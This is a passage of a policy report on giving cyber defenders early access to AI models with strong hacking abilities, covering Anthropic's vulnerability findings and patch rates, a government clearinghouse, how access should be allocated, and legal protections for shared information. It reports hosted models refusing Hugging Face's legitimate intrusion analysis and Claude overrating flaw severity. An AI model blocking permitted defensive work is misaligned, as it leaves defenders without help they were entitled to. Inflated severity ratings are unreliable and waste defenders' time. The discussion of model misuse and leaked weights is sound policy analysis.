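Most of Anthropic's findings have not reached a maintainer. By November its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports through this review process. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the confirmed flaws. It sent another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed reports.

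Serious flaws got more attention, though most were also still unpatched. Anthropic estimated in May that it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity, of which maintainers had patched 75. It gives an average repair time of two weeks for such flaws, which presumably covers only finished repairs. The other 455 will have taken longer or may never be patched. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

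### What outside checks found

The security researcher Bruce Schneier was unconvinced by the May figures, objecting in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. Anthropic answers that publishing details before users have the patches would put those users at risk. It does publish a ledger of coded entries that outsiders can later use to check that it hasn't altered a finding.

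By September the ledger had enough entries to partially check the dashboard's figures. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while the dashboard showed 421. The ledger had received only two bulk updates, which may explain some of the difference. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells competing vulnerability information, but anyone can repeat the count.

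He also found that Claude overrates severity. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. A team that trusts the model's ratings will spend part of a short early-access window on flaws that could have waited.

Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of reviewed findings are real, since the ledger then held more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. But Anthropic's rate covers findings that the outside firms reviewed, while the ledger also includes findings that went straight to maintainers. Unreliable reports take up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had to examine five findings from Mythos, of which three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

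Another 18 flaws in the ledger had patches before Anthropic reported them. Other people had found the same flaws while Anthropic's findings were waiting to be reported, and attackers could do the same.

### From a finished patch to a protected system

Anthropic's dashboard lists a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, though Anthropic warns there that users may not have installed it. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* measured how many flaws organisations repaired, and how quickly, in VPNs and other devices at the edge of their networks, which attackers can reach from the internet. Organisations fully repaired only about 54% of them during the year, and the median repair took 32 days. The data predate Mythos Preview, but installation still depends on testing, staff and the willingness to interrupt a service.

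Suppose one of Heron's partners finds a serious flaw on 9 April, its first day with the model. If the patch takes Anthropic's average of two weeks, it comes out on 23 April. A customer that takes Verizon's median of 32 days to install it is protected on 25 May, 18 days after the weights go public. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different kinds of software, but at the same pace, customers would be protected even later against a flaw found after the first day.

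Attackers have become much faster. The security company Mandiant found that the first known exploitation of a flaw came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 and 2019, and five days after it in 2023. In March 2026, Mandiant said exploitation now came an average of seven days before the patch, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

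Mandiant's average covers only the small minority of flaws that attackers went on to exploit, and a few attacks that stayed secret for months could pull it down. It doesn't mean that attackers get to most flaws first. But when attackers exploit a flaw before a patch exists, installing patches faster can't prevent the first attacks. Defenders have to find the flaw earlier, which is the part of the job that a model like Heron speeds up most.

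When attackers learn about a flaw from its patch, defenders need to install the patch before attackers can exploit the flaw. Organisations that can't install every patch at once need to decide which ones to install first. After Executive Order 14409, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive on how federal civilian agencies should set these priorities. It encourages them to start with flaws that attackers can demonstrably exploit, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

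### Hospitals, utilities and old industrial equipment

Glasswing's results are least informative about the sectors where an attack could do the most physical harm. Power, water and healthcare were not well represented among the first partners, and Anthropic did not add more organizations from these sectors until June. It has not published separate repair figures for them.

Hospitals often can't patch a scanner or an infusion pump themselves, because the software belongs to the manufacturer. The manufacturer has to prepare and test the update, and the hospital then has to take the machine out of use. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how long even an ordinary Windows update can take. Microsoft had released the patch 59 days earlier, so a 28-day window starting that day would have ended a month before the attack. WannaCry still disrupted about a third of England's 236 NHS trusts, according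 to Britain's National Audit Office, and every infected NHS organisation was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows.

Utilities have similar trouble with the computers that control pumps, turbines and switches. Operators may be able to update them only during a planned shutdown, and some are so old that their makers no longer issue patches. Better ways of finding flaws do little on their own to protect such systems, and publishing a description of a flaw could put them at greater risk.

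These operators can still reduce the risk by disconnecting equipment from the internet, separating it from office networks or watching its traffic for signs of an attack. Some of these steps can be done in days, and they can work even if the flaw isn't repaired. But operators need to know which equipment is affected and what to do about it. Small utilities and local governments may have nobody to work this out, so they gain more from clear instructions than from access to the model. Former CISA official Bob Costello makes a similar case for sharing findings with them in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

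### Gold Eagle

The US government has set up a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to handle the large volume of findings. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 called for it, and officials announced it on 14 July. The Treasury leads it with support from CISA and the Department of War, and participation is voluntary.

Findings come in through VINCE, an existing vulnerability reporting system run by the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. Software checks whether each finding looks valid, removes duplicates and ranks the rest. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), a report that meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure then opens a case in VINCE, which goes to the software's vendor or maintainer in the usual way.

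Officials have also described a larger role for Gold Eagle. A senior White House official told The Record (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*) that engineers from government and industry would help choose which flaws to fix first and work on the repairs. Gold Eagle is also supposed to keep participants from searching the same code twice and distribute patches to the operators who need them. In July, its staff were still building a way to send out findings without leaking them.

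The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but it gave no figures for flaws received, flaws repaired or fixes installed. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much the clearinghouse would achieve. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, urged the government to record a baseline because without one nobody would know whether the clearinghouse had helped.

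Moussouris thinks that validating reports before they reach maintainers would be valuable, but that CERT/CC has too few analysts. She warned that without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. Any such delay would leave maintainers less of an early-access window in which to fix flaws. If Heron's partners sent their findings to Gold Eagle on 9 April and an analyst opened them four weeks later, maintainers would hear about the flaws as the weights were published.

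Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thinks false reports are a less pressing problem now that organisations have learned to use these models better. The outside firms' results for Anthropic support him, although they don't cover the findings that weren't reviewed. Lorenc expects most people to keep reporting to maintainers first and to turn to Gold Eagle when a flaw needs national coordination. He sees more value in the government telling operators about a flaw and what they can do about it.

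Other critics question whether the government needed a new body. Alex Stamos, security chief at the company Corridor, would rather the government restore CISA's staff and relationships with operators. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and Chainguard have each started coordination projects, and it is unclear how these will fit together. Putting so many unrepaired flaws in one database also gives attackers an obvious target.

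Gold Eagle could be more useful for open-weight releases than its connection with the executive order suggests, because it handles findings and doesn't need the model that produced them. So Heron's partners could use it even if the government's framework for reviewing models covers only closed ones. It could also keep routing repairs after the weights are public, when many more people will be using the same model to find flaws.

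### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models have usually gained a given hacking ability some months after closed ones, and defenders can use those months to prepare. In July 2026 AISI put the lag at four to seven months. The four-month figure comes from short, narrow tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks with many steps, on which GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

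The lag between frontier and open-weight models in cyber performance has been shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of earlier open-weight models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar gap of four to eight months for AI abilities in general.

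The Decoder finds later tests of Kimi K3 consistent with AISI's estimate. It also describes a series of measurements by CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, in which Chinese models have trailed American ones since early 2025 while both improved. GLM-5.3 came out in August, after the estimate, and its large gains on exploit tests may have narrowed the gap again.

Anthropic expected a longer delay before other companies matched Mythos Preview. In June it predicted that many would have comparable models within six to twelve months, and said some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

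### Whether the lag is worth more than a 30-day window

At the illustrative repair rate from the previous section, and if attackers have no substitute, about 19% of defenders would finish repairs within 30 days, 57% within four months and 77% within seven. For a defender that has used the best closed model throughout, the lag helps far more than Heron's window, and 28 days with a weaker model would add little.

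But the lag helps only defenders who can use the closed model. If its provider admits only 200 organisations, others get no practice with its most advanced abilities, however many months pass before an open-weight model catches up. For them, Heron's 28 days could be the first chance to search their code with a model that capable. When the closed model is on general sale, as Opus 4.6 was, more defenders can prepare, but attackers can sign up too.

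Glasswing also shows that some defenders can do little even with the full lag. By 2 November, almost seven months after its launch and at the upper end of AISI's range, maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws reported to them. At the same pace, another 30 days would add roughly 100 patches and more than 600 new reports. Mozilla, by contrast, could do a great deal in a month. The length of a window matters most for organisations that can already repair their own code quickly, while volunteer projects need people and money before extra time will help them much.

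An open-weight developer can't rely on the lag, because it is an estimate from a few models on one institute's tests, and a single release could be well ahead of the trend. Someone could also fine-tune published weights to be better at hacking than the version AISI tested. If an open-weight model were the first to gain a new ability, defenders would have no earlier closed model to practise on, and the developer's window would be their only head start.

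## Which defenders should get the model early, and in what form?

Early access to an open-weight model helps most when it goes to people who can fix widely used software before the weights become public. Most hospitals and utilities need the resulting patches more than the model. In 2026, politics also affected who got access. CISA, the US agency that helps defend civilian networks, received Anthropic's Mythos Preview about nine weeks after the first companies. The EU's cybersecurity agency lost its promised access within days.

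### Differential access

"Differential access" means shaping who can use a model's hacking abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, turned the idea into a method in 2025, the year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* offers developers three approaches, which become stricter as models become more dangerous:

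- promote access: make the model widely available, possibly by publishing the weights, and encourage defenders to use it;
- manage access: give verified defenders stronger capabilities than the public gets, with identity checks and monitoring;
- deny by default: admit only a few selected defenders, for example when a model could give ordinary criminals the skills of a state agency.

Even the strictest approach lets some defenders in. Shutting everyone out would leave them unprepared if attackers stole the model or built an equivalent.

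The method assumes that a developer can keep adjusting access, for example by removing users if the model proves more dangerous than expected. Heron's developer can do this for only 28 days before moving from a restricted approach to the most open one.

A developer following the method first rates the model's cyber skills, including any that others could add by fine-tuning it. It then sets a goal specific enough to narrow the list of candidates, such as "find flaws in the most widely used libraries" rather than "make open-source software safer", which leaves thousands. Next, it rates each candidate's criticality (how much depends on it) and maturity (whether it can keep the model secure and put it to use). Finally, the developer chooses an approach and arranges the contracts, identity checks and monitoring.

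Organisations that score high on both criticality and maturity, such as Apple, Microsoft and the large cloud companies, get access first. So do critical organisations with low maturity, such as many power companies, but they need help to use the model. Independent researchers and universities come next, because they are skilled but less depends on them directly. They would also be among the first to lose access if the risk of misuse rose. The proposal suggests that developers could agree on a standard head start for major software makers, such as 90 days, which is more than three times what Heron's partners get.

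Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, applied the idea to US policy in 2026. Their memo for IAPS welcomes Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber but finds both too focused on access to models and on finding flaws. It recommends that the US government:

- adopt a federal strategy and negotiate agreements that guarantee agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators access to current and future models;
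- use AI to repair software the government wrote itself, which no outside company is responsible for fixing;
- develop standards and tools for automated defence, including systems that tell operators how to protect equipment they can't patch.

The memo also warns that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Open weights could help, because a security company can compress a model or specialise it for one task and then run it cheaply for many customers. But the company can start this work before publication only if the developer gives it the weights early.

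### Four selection rules and three hard cases

A developer could choose the defenders whose repairs reach the most users, those whose failure would do the most harm, or those able to act within the window. It could also give the model to governments and rely on them to protect everyone else.

Anthropic considered both reach and potential harm when it expanded Glasswing in June. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

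The table applies the four rules to a rural hospital, a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library, and a power grid in another country.

| Rule | Rural hospital | Volunteer maintainer | Foreign power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs reach the most users | No | Yes | No, but its equipment makers may qualify |
| Failure does the most harm | Yes if severity counts, no if only numbers do | Yes, through the products that use the library | Yes |
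| Able to act within the window | No | Rarely without help | Only in part |
| Governments first | Benefits only if officials pass on what they learn | The same | Depends on relations between the two countries |

Suppose the hospital serves 30,000 people. That is far below Anthropic's 100 million, yet an attack could kill patients if the next emergency room is two hours away. A rule based on severity would admit this hospital and thousands like it. But few of these hospitals can repair their own equipment, so they would be safer if the manufacturers had the model. They could also benefit from a service that *Asymmetry by Design* proposes, in which a government or developer keeps control of the model and uses it to run simulated attacks for clients that ask.

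The volunteer maintainer could protect more users than any other candidate but is among the least ready to use early access, since open-source maintainers have patched only a small share of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Leaving the maintainer out would be a mistake, because every product that uses the library would keep its flaws. The maintainer's readiness, unlike the hospital's, can improve quickly if Heron's developer pays for the maintainer's time or funds engineers to check the findings and submit tested patches.

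The power grid easily meets the harm test, but its operators can be slow to install patches, and a model that finds software flaws addresses only part of their risk. In three of the five infrastructure attacks that the 2025 proposal examines, the attackers exploited no major software flaw. For example, the criminals who shut down the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021 got in through a remote-access account that didn't require a second login step.

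Nationality further complicates the grid's case. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries in the June expansion, including France, India, Japan and South Korea. The list includes no countries in Africa or Latin America, though it may be incomplete. Choosing defenders by reach partly avoids this problem, because if the maker of a grid's control equipment has early access, its patches can protect customers in countries that no developer or government would have put on a list.

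Reach is therefore the best rule for deciding who gets the model, as long as the developer checks defenders' readiness and pays to improve it where possible. Harm is a better rule for deciding who should get patches, warnings and technical help first. Some organisations qualify under both rules, such as a large bank that writes much of its own software and employs people who can fix it.

Governments qualify for early access to defend the software they maintain. They also know more about threats than an AI developer does, and can warn operators that no developer has heard of. But they can also use the model to attack. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. A developer that wants to help defenders should therefore ask which agency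 will receive the model and for what purpose.

### Who was left out in 2026

CISA would rank near the top of most lists of government defenders, since operators from banks to power plants look to it for advice. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the agency had no access to Mythos Preview on 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced the model. The NSA was already using it, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, was reportedly testing the model too.

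The reason for CISA's delay isn't clear. Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do, and the National Cyber Director was among the officials negotiating wider access for civilian agencies. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director told lawmakers that its resources were more limited than he would like. Axios couldn't establish whether turmoil at the agency had slowed its request.

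Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) reported in June that CISA's access to Mythos was "imminent" and that the agency might scan other agencies' networks for them. Those agencies' technology chiefs had heard so little from the White House that they were asking companies about the model. CISA got full access around 10 June but still had no clear guidance on using it, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By early July, it was searching government code for flaws, according to Reuters' sources cited in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code* (Stanciuc, 2026).

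Because Mythos Preview was a hosted model that Anthropic had not released to the public, CISA could start late and still have a head start over most attackers. If it had been an open-weight model with a 28-day window like Heron's, the weights would have gone public on 5 May, about five weeks before CISA got access.

Allied governments lost access that Anthropic had already agreed to give them. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered Mythos 5, a newer model, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On 12 June the US government banned foreign nationals, including foreign employees of US companies, from using Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

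Organisations with access to the older Mythos Preview fared better. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some early users kept their access, while ENISA learned that it would not get access.

On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a select group of US companies and agencies. Even some US defenders lost access that month, including parts of the NSA, which had been among the first to use Anthropic's models, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began working with officials to restore access for international partners. But the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

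Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter against the restrictions. Chatham House argues that excluding allies does nothing to prepare the US for a shared crisis, such as a financial crash, and weakens the cooperation it would need. The government was concerned that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards, but the nationality rule was a crude remedy because it shut out ENISA's staff along with potential attackers.

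A government can keep an open-weight model from an ally only until the weights are published. ENISA could download Heron on 7 May, at the same time as the attackers it defends against.

### Commercial advantage and favouritism

Early access is also worth money. A browser maker that repairs flaws in its browser before competitors get the model can advertise a safer product. A security company can learn how to use the model, build a service around it and start selling on the day the weights come out. After publication, the partners keep their experience and any customers they have won.

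The developer may favour applicants that are large customers, or hesitate to help a security company that competes with it. IAPS suggests letting an independent body vet applicants when the developer has such a conflict of interest.

Government involvement can make favouritism harder to detect. Executive Order 14409 doesn't define a "trusted partner", and officials have withheld the messages in which they cleared particular organisations. An excluded company can't tell whether it failed a security test, lacked political support or was never considered.

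Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, objects to selection more broadly. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models are the fastest way to equip every defender, "not just the biggest companies". His business depends on open models, but Chatham House, which has no such interest, also worries about a gap between those with access and those without. It expects fears of such a gap to grow under a "trusted partners" scheme for selected countries, an idea discussed at G7 leaders' meetings.

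A list full of large companies doesn't prove favouritism, though, because Apple and Microsoft would pass almost any test based on reach. It would be stronger evidence if the developer had rejected a comparable company that met the same criteria, but outsiders can check this only if they know the criteria and the names.

Heron's developer could publish its criteria for choosing partners before it selects any, and name the partners after it releases the weights on 7 May. Naming them earlier would show thieves where to look for the model. Once the weights are public, no one needs to steal them, so an open-weight developer has less reason to keep its partners secret indefinitely than the provider of a hosted model, whose partners remain targets.

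### When hosted models refused to help

When Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its systems in July 2026, its staff first sent records of the attack to leading hosted models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

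The team then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure and used it to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken days. The attack data and the stolen credentials in it never left Hugging Face's systems.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, took the episode as proof that US companies should not restrict their models on tasks that Chinese models perform without objection. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, but wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Four days later, one of its staff published *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide to preparing a local model (Boudier, 2026).

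Ondrejka (2026) argues in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that access rules mostly bind defenders, because attackers use stolen accounts and leaked models while defenders go through procurement and audits. Ondrejka, an executive at a company that sells AI software to the military, acknowledges a commercial interest. He also concedes the main objection, that intruders can steal a verified defender's login and an insider could misuse a self-hosted model that has no safeguards.

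A provider can switch off refusals for defenders it has checked, which solves the easier of Hugging Face's two problems. OpenAI (2026) admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber after the intrusion, but approval that arrives after an attack has begun may be too late. The other problem is that the defender still has to send sensitive material to someone else's servers.

This incident shows that a weaker model can be more useful in an emergency than a stronger one if it is available and doesn't refuse the work. But it is only one incident, and without their safeguards the hosted models might have done the work as well as GLM-5.2 or better.

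### Weights, hosted access or a controlled facility

Before publication, Heron's developer can give partners a copy of the weights, let them use the model on its servers, or have them work at a secure site where the model never leaves the building.

| Form of access | Confidentiality of the partner's data | Risk of a leak | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | High, because code and attack data stay in-house | Highest, because nobody can recall a stolen copy | Highest for teams with their own hardware and specialists |
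| Hosted access | Lower, because the provider may see code and unrepaired flaws | Lower, because the provider can close a stolen account | High for small teams, unless safeguards block the work |
| Controlled facility | Depends on who runs the site | Lowest, although insiders remain a risk | Good for reviewing code, poor for emergencies and live networks |

The number of partners matters most when each has a copy of the weights. At the illustrative rate used earlier, 0.02 leaks per partner per year, the chance of at least one leak in 28 days is 1.5% with ten partners, about 7% with 50, and 26% with 200.

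A leak would harm the developer of an open-weight model like Heron less than the owner of a closed one, because Heron's weights are due to become public anyway. A leak at a random moment in the window would make them public 14 days early on average. But it would also prevent the developer from postponing the release if partners found the model more dangerous than expected. The case for giving partners copies of the weights is therefore strongest when the developer is already confident that it will publish.

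Hosted access carries less risk of a leak but makes partners depend on the provider and its government. The US order of 12 June interrupted the work of everyone using Mythos 5, whereas a partner with its own copy of a model could have kept it running. Developers hosting a model also need to monitor it for misuse, but the records they collect could reveal a bank's weaknesses. IAPS suggests encryption methods and isolated processors that would let a provider check for misuse without reading everything.

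A sensible plan for Heron would be to give copies to perhaps ten large software makers that have strong security and their own hardware. The volunteer maintainer, who probably has neither, should get free hosted access with fewer refusals, plus help with patches. A company that the developer doesn't trust with a copy could use the model in a controlled facility, if it can bring its source code there. The hospital and most power grid operators need no access, as long as their suppliers are among the partners.

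All the vetting has to happen before 9 April, while the government is still testing the model. Two weeks of security checks and contracts after that date would use up half of the partners' time with Heron.

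## What protects the information a developer hands over?

If a partner leaks an unreleased model, the developer can sue for breach of contract. Developers have less recourse against governments. US and EU rules keep much of what a developer submits from the public and competitors, but they do less to stop officials from using it. They also rarely prevent a court from ordering the developer to produce its own copy of the material.

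### What changes hands

The company behind Heron, the fictional open-weight model, might give a government five kinds of information.

| Information | Harm if it leaks | Possible use against the developer | Secrecy once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, or access to the model | Attackers or rivals get the model early | Officials find abilities that could justify restrictions | None left |
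| Test results | Attackers learn how to draw out dangerous abilities | Claimants can show what the developer knew before release | Partly lost, since anyone can test the model |
| Security arrangements | Thieves can plan a break-in | A regulator may treat weaknesses as a breach of duty | Still needed, since the same systems protect the next model |
| Flaws found in other people's software | Attackers exploit them before a repair | The software's maker may blame the developer for careless handling | Still needed until users install patches |
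| Release plans | Rivals can time their own launches | Officials learn how long they have to intervene | None left |

Heron's weights need protection only for the 60 days between the first notice and publication, unlike a hosted model's, which stay secret for as long as the provider can guard them. After publication, the greater risk to Heron's developer is a leak of details about an unrepaired flaw or its own security.

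The safest course is for the developer to keep the weights and let officials test a hosted version, because the agency then has no copy to lose. But tests that simulate tampering require full access to the weights. Officials could run those tests on the developer's premises and take away only the results. Latham & Watkins expects the limits on government access to weights to influence many developers' decisions about whether to take part (*President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026).

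### Public-records requests and trade secrets

In the US, Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from someone outside the government.

The Supreme Court broadened this exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much food-stamp money each participating shop received. Lower courts had protected such figures only if releasing them was likely to cause substantial competitive harm, but the Court dropped that requirement. Commercial information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

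Later decisions have narrowed the exemption somewhat. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency can withhold a document only if it reasonably foresees harm from releasing it. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that this means harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests. In 2023 the appeals court in Washington held that the information must also be commercial in itself. The government had withheld the names of companies that supplied drugs for executions, and the court ruled that possible damage to their business did not make the names commercial. A warning that Heron can attack pumps might fail this test, although a list of the developer's customers would probably pass.

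Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but doesn't oblige it to. The obligation comes from the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. Violators can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. The Act applies mainly to employees, so a contractor who tests Heron may be bound only by contract. The Act also doesn't restrict what an agency does with the information internally.

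A developer can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), but it can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its documents. Under a 1987 executive order, agencies generally have to warn a company before releasing information it has marked as confidential, which gives the company time to object. These procedures help a developer contest a planned release, but they don't help after a leak.

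### Laws for infrastructure and cyber threats

Two other US laws offer stronger protection for a narrower range of information. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 covers non-public information about the security of systems such as power grids and water supplies. It applies only if a company voluntarily submits the information to the Department of Homeland Security, where CISA runs the programme, and asks for protection in writing. A report that goes only to the NSA or the Commerce Department doesn't qualify.

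The government can't release protected information under public-records laws. If the company submitted the information in good faith, neither agencies nor private litigants can use it directly in a civil case without the company's written consent. But officials may use it in criminal investigations and disclose it to Congress. Anyone who obtains the same facts elsewhere may use them.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. The U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2018) defines indicators to include information needed to identify a security vulnerability or a method of exploiting one. Information about a browser flaw that Heron finds therefore qualifies. Heron's weights and release date don't, and neither would evidence that Heron could help someone make a pathogen.

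For information that does qualify, the 2015 Act offers several protections:

- Agencies must withhold it from public-records requests and have no discretion to release it.
- Sharing it doesn't waive trade secret protection or legal privilege.
- No government may use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, although it may inform rules on the security of information systems.
- Nobody can sue a private company for sharing or receiving it in accordance with the Act.
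- Companies that exchange it for security purposes don't violate antitrust law.

The antitrust shield matters for defender early access because partners are often competitors. Two browser makers testing Heron can compare the flaws they find and help each other fix them. The shield doesn't cover agreements on prices or exchanges of customer lists and competitive plans, so they shouldn't discuss how each will market its safer browser.

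To keep the liability shield, a company that shares an indicator electronically with the government generally has to use the process run by the Department of Homeland Security. The president may designate another department to run a second process, but not the Defense Department or the NSA. A developer that sends flaws directly to the NSA during a model review could therefore lose the shield, even though the NSA has a leading role in that review.

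It is also unclear how the Act applies to Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse for flaws. CISA supports it, so officials may consider it part of the Homeland Security process. Terms of participation could settle this, but Bot Mutiny found none listed among the records the government withheld in October. Ropes & Gray advises participants to confirm that what they exchange stays within the Act's safe harbour.

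### An Act that keeps expiring

Congress gave the 2015 Act a ten-year term and has since renewed it only for short periods. It first lapsed on 30 September 2025. A funding law of 12 November revived it until 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. After a second lapse, President Trump signed another renewal on 3 February. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that it applied retroactively from the original expiry and ran until 30 September 2026. A further stopgap extended the Act to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

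The Act was therefore only just in force in early December 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years and the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul will support a long renewal only with limits on CISA, an agency whose past work he considers a threat to free speech. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the House introduced another stopgap on 8 December. That bill would fund the government until 19 March 2027. If the Act's extension ends on the same day, the Act will expire in the middle of the government's test of any model on Heron's calendar.

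Information that companies shared while the Act was in force stays protected after it expires. Sharing during a lapse is risky because a company can't know whether Congress will make the next renewal retroactive, as it did in February. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warns that without the protections, companies may share less with the government and with each other. The think tank CNAS similarly argues in *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) that repeated stopgaps undermine the certainty both sides need. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse is especially exposed to a lapse because, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the government itself says the clearinghouse requires these protections.

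### What an executive order's promise adds

Executive Order 14409 makes the government's access to a model subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The White House text also mentions limits on use, so the unpublished framework may restrict what officials can do with a submission. But the order creates no right that a developer could enforce in court. According to Latham & Watkins, the order also doesn't address whether public-records law covers information sent to the clearinghouse, or whether officials may use that information in enforcement.

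The promise still has some legal value because it could serve as the assurance of privacy mentioned in *Argus Leader*, which would make it easier for an agency to withhold a developer's test results. It is also an instruction from the president, which most officials would follow.

Compensation after a breach is less likely. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might have to pay a pesticide maker for using or disclosing its trade secrets, but only for data the company had submitted while a statute expressly guaranteed confidentiality. The Trade Secrets Act did not provide that guarantee. An order that offers "appropriate" protection and disclaims enforceable rights seems to offer even less assurance. Heron's developer would be safer with a signed agreement that names the people who may see the model, limits how they may use it and sets a date for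 deleting it.

### Agreements with the government's testers

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The announced terms gave it access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on testing and reducing risks. The institute and its British counterpart planned to give the companies feedback on safety. The announcement didn't cover how long the institute could keep a model or its test results, or which other agencies could see them, though the full agreements may.

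A federal laboratory can offer more protection by signing a cooperative research and development agreement. By law, it then may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information it receives from the company. It may also withhold results of the joint work from the public for up to five years. An open-weight developer could ask for this kind of agreement, with a shorter withholding period for results about the model itself, since anyone can check those once the weights are published.

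Confidentiality also depends on where information goes inside the government. By November 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A promise not to disclose results outside the government wouldn't prevent officials from sharing them with that office.

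### Article 78 in the EU

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, expressly including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must secure it properly and must delete it when they no longer need it. These rules cover the developer's notice and later submissions about a systemic-risk model.

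Under the EU's founding treaties, EU officials also have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave their jobs. If the Commission unlawfully discloses a trade secret, the developer can claim damages in the EU's courts. This is a firmer basis for compensation than the US order provides.

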